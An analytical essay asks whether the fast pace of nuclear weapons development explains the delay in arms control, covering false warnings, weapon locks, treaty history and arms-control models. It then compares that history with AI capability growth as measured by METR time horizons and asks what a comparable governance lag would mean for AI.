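A four-megaton explosion in North Carolina would have been a catastrophe, but not a nuclear war. A 1959 Sandia study warned that "an accident might be mistaken for the opening round" of one. That mistake was more likely during a crisis than in January 1961, and the Soviet Union would have been unlikely to start a war with a single bomb on rural North Carolina.

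### False warnings in 1960 and 1979

On 5 October 1960, five days after a new early-warning radar in Greenland began operating, it picked up echoes from the moon and reported a possible missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) puts the certainty of the warning at 99.9 percent. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, an official study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives a much less alarming account, in which the system had not predicted where any missiles would land, and both NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, and the American bomber command treated the alarm as false.

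On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. The same false attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at bomber headquarters. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post took off without the president. Officers then checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that people were skeptical from the start because relations with Moscow were not especially tense.

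Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, described a night when an assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when NORAD's computers produced another false warning, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip.

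### Controls that needed no treaty

Governments could reduce some of these dangers without a treaty. The earliest American control was civilian custody. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put all the country's bombs under a civilian commission, but presidents gradually gave them back to the military. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, finds no single decision behind the change. Truman transferred a few complete weapons in 1951, and Eisenhower transferred many more. In 1957 Eisenhower authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain situations without asking him. Newer bombs had their nuclear cores sealed inside, so civilians could no longer keep the cores while the military held the rest.

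The commission held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953. By the time he left in 1961 there were some 18,000, and a paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* put the commission's share at less than 10 percent. The commission's control of the bombs began within about a year of Hiroshima and had largely disappeared before the first test ban.

Locks on the weapons came much later. By 1960 some American bombs in Europe were on allied aircraft, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single American sentry on the runway. Kennedy stopped sending such weapons to allies until there were plans to lock them, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The main type was an electromechanical switch that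 kept a weapon from working until someone entered a numerical code.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the locks would stop a deranged individual and deter troops from using the weapons without permission. They would not reliably stop an organized group that had seized a weapon and had time to bypass its lock. Wiesner expected technicians to finish installing the locks by August 1964 at a cost of about $23 million. But many of the weapons in Europe still had no locks in 1974, and fitting them took two more years. The locks also could not prevent a false warning.

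During the missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles over Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter. This "hotline" opened on 30 August, eighteen years after Hiroshima but only ten months after the crisis. It was much easier to agree on than the test ban signed that month, because neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

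The norm against using nuclear weapons has no clear starting date. According to the paper Belk forwarded, American policy in the 1950s was to treat them as available in a war "for use as other munitions". Yet the United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. In each war, their main opponents had no nuclear weapons but had the backing of a nuclear power, so fear of retaliation may explain some of the restraint, though probably not all of it. Each war fought without nuclear weapons probably made using them in the next one harder to justify.

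But a norm does not prevent threats. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* reports that President Putin put Russia's strategic forces on "special combat readiness" during the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### What survival says about the risk

If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The table applies this formula to the eighteen years before the test ban and to the 81 years from Hiroshima to 2026. The yearly risks are illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure.

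| Yearly risk | Chance of war within 18 years | Chance of avoiding war for 18 years | Chance of avoiding war for 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 91% | 67% |
| 1% | 17% | 83% | 44% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% | 19% |
| 5% | 60% | 40% | 2% |

Avoiding war for eighteen years is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 1 percent as at 5 percent. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible should then favor the lower one by about two to one. That is weak evidence for a question of this importance. Even at 15 percent a year, the world would have had about a one in twenty chance of avoiding war.

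The full 81 years without nuclear war are much stronger evidence. A period that long without one is about 28 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1 percent as if it is 5 percent, so a constant risk of 5 percent looks very doubtful. But the risk surely changed as weapon locks, satellites and the hotline came into use and relations between the superpowers changed, so the quiet decades after 1963 are weak evidence about the danger before then.

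Only the United States had the bomb for the first four years, and much of the later risk may have fallen in a few weeks of 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. If the chance of war was 10 percent that year and 0.3 percent in each of the other seventeen, the chance over all eighteen years was about 14 percent, close to the result for a steady 1 percent a year. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even.

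These figures also do not measure how much an earlier test ban would have reduced the danger. Adopting a limit sooner helps only as much as the limit itself does, and the 1963 treaty left the weapons in place. The false warning of 1979 came after the treaty.

Survivorship bias makes the record even harder to interpret. If a nuclear war would have left no one to study the Cold War, then anyone studying it would find that the world had survived, however high the risk had been, and that survival would not be evidence that the risk was low.

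A war in 1962 would almost certainly have left many people alive, so this argument applies only in part. Suppose it would have halved the number of people able to ask the question. If those who ask reason as though they were picked at random from everyone who asks, their survival favors a yearly risk of 1 percent over 5 percent by 1.6 to one, instead of 2.1 to one. Some philosophers reject this adjustment, arguing that a person's own existence is also evidence that the risk was low, which brings the ratio back to 2.1 to one.

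Officials in charge of the American arsenal relied on past survival in this way. A safety review in the late 1960s set a standard of no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental nuclear explosion across the whole arsenal. In the mid-1970s, experts at Sandia found that they could not calculate the risk for any weapon in certain kinds of accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that because no such explosion had happened, they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. But even if the yearly risk had been one in a hundred, ten thousand times the standard, there would have been a 74 percent chance of thirty years without an explosion.

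### Safeguards or luck

Many people credit deterrence and good safeguards with preventing nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed away from war because they knew what it would do. Beloborodov, a Soviet officer in Cuba, said of the short-range weapons there that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war". People recognized the warnings of 1960 and 1979 as false by checking them against other information. After the alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* also disputes the claim that false warnings nearly led the United States to war.

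The number of near misses gives this view some support. If there were twenty and each had a 10 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was only 12 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it was 82 percent. So either most of the incidents were less dangerous than they sound, or the world was very lucky.

The National Security Archive summarizes criticism by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who doubts that the safeguards were as good as Brown believed. The same false warning might have ended differently if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Sagan also argues that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrongly loaded tape avoided asking why such a small fault could spread so far through the system. Brown also could not vouch for Soviet safeguards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could launch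 a largely automatic nuclear strike if it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions.

Goldsboro fits both views, since the last switch held but switches of that kind sometimes failed. To estimate how lucky that was, engineers would need to know how often such switches went through comparable shocks without operating, as well as the thirty-odd times they operated by accident. For false warnings, the most useful evidence would be how crews behaved when they believed an alarm was real, especially during a crisis. Evidence that they reliably checked a second source before acting would support Brown, unless they checked only because the world was calm, which would support Sagan.

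The Soviet submarine B-59 is the hardest case to judge, because the crew's discipline and a blocked stairway may both have helped prevent a nuclear launch. Russia's records of the submarine operation might show what authority Captain Savitsky had and how far the crew went in carrying out his order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but Russia has not declassified them.

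## Whether the speed of weapons development caused the delay

Nuclear weapons developed quickly and governments were slow to limit them, but the speed may not have caused the delay. The same governments might have argued just as long over a weapon that never changed. At least four other explanations are plausible, and each leads to different expectations about when agreements should succeed.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
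|---|---|
| Speed of the technology | Talks fail while a weapon is changing quickly and succeed once it stops |
| US-Soviet rivalry | Agreements follow better relations, whatever the weapon is doing |
| Lack of verification | Governments limit what they can check and leave the rest alone |
| Unequal positions | The side ahead refuses to stop and the side behind refuses to stay there, so they agree only when they are roughly level |
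| Secrecy and domestic politics | Talks fail because officials lack facts or fear critics at home, even when a deal would suit both countries |

These causes are hard to separate. Rivalry made both governments hurry their weapons programs and also made them reluctant to sign treaties. Fast development and failed talks could therefore have occurred together even if neither caused the other.

### How speed can prevent an agreement

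Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal between two rivals, one of which could secretly build a new weapon while the other watches for signs of it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first country has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses, G is its gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

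A faster technology means a higher λ, which can quickly increase the need for monitoring. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 5 percent chance of success in each period, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The required chance of detection rises to 33 percent if the chance of success is 10 percent, and to 88 percent if it is 20 percent.

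Speed alone does not rule out a deal in this model. If inspectors could see everything relevant and learn nothing else, they would catch any cheating at once, and the country relying on them would be no worse off than without a deal. But inspectors good enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman consider this trade-off between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control.

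One of their examples is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. The two governments could not settle their dispute over Iraq's weapons, even though the weapons no longer existed.

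In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later the trailing country cheats, the faster it can catch up and the less time its rival has to respond. The paper's main example uses illustrative figures, not estimates. In it, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than 6 over two years, and both countries have reason to keep the agreement for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months.

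In both models, speed is harmful because it makes cheating harder to detect or respond to in time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) raises the related problem that rapid technical change can make a treaty's verification methods obsolete. So speed should have mattered most in the nuclear case where a new weapon was about to become harder to monitor.

### The record from 1946 to 1972

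The failure of international control in 1946 is the strongest evidence against speed as the main cause. American designers tested nothing better than the Nagasaki bomb until the spring of 1948, and production had almost stopped. Diplomats had the Baruch Plan ten months after the bomb arrived, and the weapon barely changed for almost two years after that. This weakens the argument that the bomb arrived too suddenly for them to cope.

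American officials did not feel rushed either. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a war plan whose drafters expected the American monopoly to last until 1956. In 1948 General Groves, who had run the wartime project, described Soviet industry compared with American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He also thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a program to detect Soviet tests. Officials underestimated the speed of the Soviet program, and a more accurate forecast might have made them keener to negotiate.

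Speed is a more plausible cause of the delay in the case of the hydrogen bomb. American scientists tested a full-scale device less than two years after finding a workable idea, and the program was hard to stop by the time the disarmament panel proposed a test ban in 1952. But President Truman had received the outline of a mutual pledge in November 1949, when there was no workable design. His government did not pursue it then, and his senior advisers dismissed the panel's version three years later. The officials who refused were more worried that the Soviet Union would get ahead, or use a ban to catch up, than about verification, which was not the decisive problem because the United States could probably have detected a Soviet test from abroad.

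Verification explains what the 1963 treaty covered. The negotiators needed only ten days once they left out underground tests, which might have required inspectors to monitor. Röhrlich makes the general point in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The Soviet Union had been turning down similar offers since 1959, however, so verification does not explain the treaty's date.

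The treaty's date partly fits the speed explanation. Both superpowers had just finished large test series, and the record yield had stopped rising in 1961, so they were giving up an activity they needed less than before. However, the United States was deploying intercontinental missiles by the hundred at the time, so the arms race had moved to areas the treaty did not cover without slowing down.

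Rivalry is part of any explanation, because countries that trust each other do not need arms control. But an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that countries have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed SALT I in May 1972 while the United States was escalating its war against North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. According to Kieninger, Nixon had repeatedly considered sacrificing the agreement to avoid defeat there. This history does not support the claim in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) that meaningful agreements are impossible when one side wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to overturn it.

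Inequality between the two powers fits more of the episodes than any other explanation. In 1946 the United States would not give up its bombs first, and the Soviet Union would not stop work before it had one. The same problem came up with the hydrogen bomb, and SALT I had to wait until the two missile forces were roughly equal. But unequal countries can agree if each expects to gain something. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have let different supporters pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time.

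Secrecy and domestic politics mostly made other obstacles worse. Better-informed officials would probably not have changed Stalin's mind in 1946, but secrecy kept the idea of a hydrogen bomb test ban from being properly considered. Domestic politics sometimes caused delays directly, most clearly in the talks on MIRVs.

### Why MIRVs were different

There was a technical deadline for banning MIRVs, because a ban would need inspectors once the test flights were over. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) adds that once one country had tested its MIRVs enough to rely on them, the other would have to assume the first was deploying them.

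The subcommittee heard 15 witnesses for the report and considered freeze resolutions that 113 House members had sponsored or cosponsored. In October 1969 it found no firm evidence that either side had passed the point of no return, but it thought very little time remained.

A simple halt to testing would not have been enough because, as witnesses pointed out, a country could still test a MIRV system by releasing only one warhead, launching deep inside its own territory, or hiding the flight in clouds of radar-reflecting chaff. The subcommittee wanted extra agreements on how both countries would conduct future missile launches, and recommended leaving these to the SALT negotiators, who had not yet met. Working out a reliable ban would take time, and every month of testing made the ban less useful.

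Multiple warheads fit the explanation that fast weapons development delayed governance. Within two years of their first flight, the United States had moved from an equal position to a lead and had made inspectors necessary for a limit that previously didn't need them. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* also describes multiple warheads as a case of technology overtaking arms control.

But the American government also wasted much of the time it had. Kieninger reports that Clark Clifford, the outgoing defense secretary, warned in November 1968 that the change of president could set preparations back by a year. The delay lasted almost exactly that long. Nixon had told Soviet leaders that he would not be bound by anything President Johnson agreed with them, and he wanted progress on other disputes before talks began. He also wanted MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009)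 recounts that Henry Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 he should have considered more carefully where MIRVs would lead in 1969 and 1970.

Supporters of MIRVs cited the Soviet Union's supposed progress to argue that a ban was not worth pursuing. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, testified that the Soviet Union might deploy a three-warhead missile without any more test flights. But Krepon notes that the Soviet tests were not of true MIRVs, and Foster told the subcommittee that he knew of nobody in American intelligence who thought the Soviet Union had finished testing.

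### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and battleships

If speed were the main cause of delay, governments should have controlled slower technologies sooner. Chemical weapons are a good test of this. Germany first used poison gas on a large scale in April 1915. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned making and keeping them. Agreement on a ban took ten years for use and almost 78 for possession.

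Chemical weapons did change during that time. In the 1930s chemists discovered nerve agents, which are much deadlier than the gases of the First World War, and in the 1950s they developed more persistent ones. But almost four decades then passed without a comparable advance before governments agreed on the full ban. Governments had in some ways acted even before chemical weapons arrived. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that countries adopted rules on poison gas, submarines and air-delivered weapons around 1900, and that these rules failed in wartime.

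The 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons came sooner than any comparable limit on nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban on using theirs. The pace of technology probably doesn't explain the difference. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares several kinds of arms control and suggests that restraint was easier with chemical and biological weapons because they had limited military value. This is one author's qualitative judgment, but it is plausible, because a country gives up much less by renouncing gas than by renouncing a bomb that can destroy a city.

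The Biological Weapons Convention shows how quickly governments can agree when they leave out verification. Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) contrasts the convention with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets countries demand inspections of suspected sites, although none has ever done so. The Biological Weapons Convention ended the agreement lag for biological weapons in 1972, but much of the danger remained.

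Battleships provide some evidence that speed does matter. The main naval powers limited them in 1922, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this partly to how long a violation would take. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies would notice a violation long before the ship was ready. Factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit any, largely because they would have discovered how few weapons it had.

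Slow construction made battleships easier to limit, but so did their size and their lack of a civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* treats two features other than speed as central to arms control: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply a technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. A technology that changes slowly can still be hard to control for both reasons.

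### Races against rivals who were not racing

Governments respond to how fast they think a rival is moving, and they can be badly wrong. Fear of a German atomic bomb was the main reason Allied scientists called for an American one. In June 1942, however, German leaders decided against a full-scale program because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war and needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

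The Allies did not know that Germany had dropped out of the race. By that autumn the United States had spent less than 1 percent of what its program eventually cost, so it did nearly all the work without German competition. The Americans continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and carried out their first test in July.

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when German scientists had just discovered fission. Without that fear, the United States might not have paid for a crash program during the war, and the bomb might have arrived several years later, possibly after Stalin's death in 1953. Nobody can know whether his successors would have accepted international control, but they would probably have been no less willing than he was.

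The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1961. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1961 new intelligence showed that he had only a handful. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later put the number at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

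The false estimate helped to justify a large American buildup, but belief in it cannot have been the only motive, because the United States kept building long after it learned the estimate was wrong and ended up with 1,054 land-based missiles. The belief also did not stop the superpowers from beginning test ban talks and suspending their tests in 1958, when American fears were at their height.

Khrushchev's bluff may also have affected those talks by giving him a reason to resist inspections, even if he had no intention of cheating. Foreign inspectors traveling around the Soviet Union in 1960 might have discovered how few missiles it had, just as inspectors in the 1930s would have discovered Britain's empty stores. Secrecy made the Soviet program look faster than it was and made an agreement harder to verify.

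These two episodes are good evidence that a perceived race can speed up weapons development, but weaker evidence that such a race delays limits on weapons.

### How much of the lag speed explains

The speed of weapons development probably explains only a small part of the eighteen-year delay between Hiroshima and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The governments failed to agree when the bomb was barely changing, and they passed up limits they could have verified. Rivalry and unequal positions explain most of those refusals. The governments' eventual agreements depended largely on what they could verify. If the hydrogen bomb had taken twice as long to develop, the governments would have had more time to propose a ban on testing it, but there is little evidence that Truman or Stalin would have used that time.

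The speed of weapons development explains more of the 23-year gap between the first MIRV test and the first ratified limit on warheads. If testing had gone more slowly, the simple ban would have remained possible for longer, perhaps until a president who wanted it took office. Even then, the Soviet Union would have had to agree.

Speed had a much larger effect on the capability lag, so fast development can make a delay far more dangerous even if it doesn't lengthen it. The record yield grew about 3,300-fold between Hiroshima and the 1963 test ban. If each doubling had taken twice as long and the treaty had still come in 1963, the record yield would have grown a little under 60-fold (the square root of 3,300), and the largest bomb would have been smaller than one megaton.

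A single history cannot settle what caused the delay. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early struggle over atomic energy is in some ways one observation ("n=1"), because a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend focusing less on the outcome than on how people formed their beliefs and made decisions. Evidence of this kind favors the judgment above, since officials who rejected limits usually wrote about Soviet cheating or the American lead, and seldom about a lack of time. But people do not always record their real reasons, and the speed of the technology may have narrowed the officials' choices without their noticing.

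Counting the later episodes separately adds only limited evidence, because the same two governments took part in nearly all of them and each failure affected the next negotiation. Chemical weapons, biological weapons and battleships add a few more cases, but they involve many of the same countries and differ from nuclear weapons in much more than speed. The most useful comparison would be a weapon that developed just as fast among countries with little reason to fear each other, but none of these cases fits that description.

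## The argument from the nuclear precedent to fast AI

The argument from precedent is that nuclear weapons outran governance, so fast AI progress will too. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Institutions lagged behind nuclear weapons. Rival governments took many years to accept binding limits, and the early limits were narrow.
2. The speed of weapons development was a substantial cause of the lag.
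3. AI capability is growing at least as fast as nuclear weapons did, relative to the institutions that would have to limit it.
4. No difference between the two cases cancels the effect.
5. So people should expect a dangerous period in which AI has no adequate limits.

The nuclear history supports the first premise well. The second is weak, because rivalry and unequal positions explain most of the delay before the 1963 test ban. But someone who believes the conclusion can replace it with the more modest claim that speed determines how much a capability grows during a delay, whatever its cause. They would then need another reason to expect slow agreement on AI, and rivalry between the United States and China is an obvious candidate. The fourth premise depends partly on how easily countries can check on each other. Both versions of the argument hold only if AI is growing quickly compared with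 the institutions around it.

### Who argues this and in what form

Most writers make only part of the argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to stating the premise about growth. He compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. He mentions nuclear weapons as a technology that reshaped world politics, but not as evidence that laws come late.

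Scholars who have studied the bomb's history are more cautious about predicting from it. Ord recommends treating it as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and not as a map. Dasdan reaches a conclusion similar to the argument's, but bases it on competition instead of speed. Dasdan rates transformative AI higher than nuclear weapons, climate change or bank runs on an index of how hard it is for rivals to cooperate. The ratings are Dasdan's own, so they reflect Dasdan's belief more than they test it.

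AI's speed can also be a reason to distrust the nuclear comparison. Hatz cites a critic, Sepasspour, who lists AI's fast and uncertain development among its differences from nuclear technology. This is compatible with the argument from precedent, because AI could be moving too fast for institutions modeled on the nuclear ones, which would make the lag worse.

### Why a lag would raise several risks at once

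*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) names three kinds of risk: people losing control of AI systems, attackers using AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up".

A governance lag could increase all of these risks because the same general-purpose models contribute to each. Training that makes a model better at long software projects may also make it better at finding security flaws, running AI experiments and replacing office workers. But the remedies differ, and governments might need tests for dangerous biological knowledge, security rules for the companies that hold the models, and support for people who lose their jobs. They would have to prepare these at the same time, with many of the same experts.

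Delay in regulating one use of AI can also leave less time to regulate others. If nobody limits the use of AI in AI research, progress may speed up, and models will then be more capable by the time rules on biology or employment arrive. The risks would not all grow at the same rate, however, because a biological attack also requires materials and laboratory skill, and unemployment depends on how quickly businesses adopt the technology.

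### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used measure of AI's growth is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model itself may need only minutes for a job that would take a person a day or more.

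METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the standard version, the model's chance of completing a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one-half chance of success. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, those tasks would take a person just under seven hours.

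Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and about 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks in November 2026. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, or one about every four months, which is close to their estimate even though the tasks have changed.

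Growth was slower from 2019 through 2025, at a little less than two doublings a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is not far above the forecast, though the new tasks make the comparison loose.

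Individual time horizons are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model and had often guessed how long those would take a person. The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Errors as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and the estimated doubling time inaccurate.

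### The nuclear delays at AI's pace

Capability lag depends on the length of a delay and the doubling time. The table shows how much an AI time horizon would grow over four intervals from the nuclear history, first at METR's November rate and then at one doubling every seven months, roughly the average for 2019 through 2025.

| Interval | Length | Growth in the largest nuclear yield | AI growth, doubling every 3.6 months | AI growth, doubling every 7 months |
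|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilienthal's consultants write their plan, 1946 | 52 days | None | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Hiroshima to the US Atomic Energy Act | 12 months | Very little | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| General Advisory Committee's report to the Mike test | 36 months | About 210-fold | About 1,000-fold | 35-fold |
| Nehru's appeal to the Partial Test Ban Treaty | 112 months | 3.3-fold | About 2.3 billion-fold | About 66,000-fold |

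The second row is the most informative. The bomb barely changed while Congress debated the Atomic Energy Act, so the law that passed dealt with much the same weapon. If Congress took as long over AI, it would start with models that could complete a day's work in about half of their attempts and finish with models that could complete two weeks' work equally often. This is a modest extrapolation, since time horizons rose about sevenfold a year between March 2025 and November 2026.

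Nuclear yields sometimes grew as fast as AI time horizons. In the three years between the advisers' warning about the hydrogen bomb and the first test, the largest yield grew faster than time horizons would at the slower AI rate. But time horizons have kept growing through periods as long as those in which the largest yield did not increase.

### Why thirty-one doublings is not a forecast

The last row of the table is only arithmetic. At METR's rate, 112 months contain about 31 doublings. Starting from 27 hours, the length of task a model can do would grow to some 30 million years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could time a person on such a task, and it's unclear what it would mean for a model to complete one.

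The calculation also assumes that nothing will interrupt the growth. Improving AI takes computing power, electricity, money and research ideas, and some of these may run short. Nuclear yields grew rapidly until the Mike test and much more slowly afterward.

Growth could also speed up, because AI models now help to develop their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined this effect from inside the company, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully judge this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

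AI could therefore change enormously during a nine-year delay, but nobody can say by what factor. The twelve-month figure is much more useful because it depends on the recent trend continuing for only one more year.

### Why a time horizon is not like a yield

Yield is a physical quantity. A two-megaton bomb releases twice as much energy as a one-megaton bomb, and by the cube-root rule it flattens about 59 percent more ground. Engineers can make the same kind of comparison between any two bombs, even ones with different designs.

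AI capability has no fixed unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts it with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. AI test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so Lewis doubts they can show whether AI is improving exponentially. A small rise in a score might reflect a huge gain in what a model can do, or the reverse.

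Time horizons avoid some of this problem because they are measured in hours, which people understand. But equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reexamined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to the one METR assumes. This makes some of the older growth look less impressive, but it is a weaker objection to recent growth, which was above 30 minutes.

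The larger problem is that a time horizon does not measure harm. Someone who knows a bomb's yield can estimate how much of a city it would destroy. But a model that can do 54-hour programming tasks might be no more dangerous than one that can do 27-hour tasks, or it might be newly able to break into systems that were previously secure. Time horizons double every 3.6 months and yields once doubled every nine, but it makes little sense to conclude that AI is growing two and a half times as fast as the bomb did. The comparison is better evidence about rule-making, since it suggests that several generations of models would appear while a legislature worked on one law.

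### Evidence that AI is growing more slowly

METR's trend comes mainly from tasks with answers that a computer can check, which companies can train models on by rewarding correct answers. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR also tested work that requires judgment. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

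*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents a more direct challenge by comparing forecasts based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. One extrapolation implied that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes, so the extrapolation was 133 times higher. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

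This is good evidence that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about growth, because four months is a short period and researchers probably give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also discusses whether some of the tasks were impossible.

If progress is much slower than METR's trend suggests, and AI cannot do every human job until 2040, governments would have considerably more time, but not necessarily enough. That is thirteen or fourteen years away, less than the interval between Hiroshima and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. AI could also become dangerous well before it can do every job. A slower forecast helps most if governments use the extra years. Truman's officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last, and largely failed to use the time.

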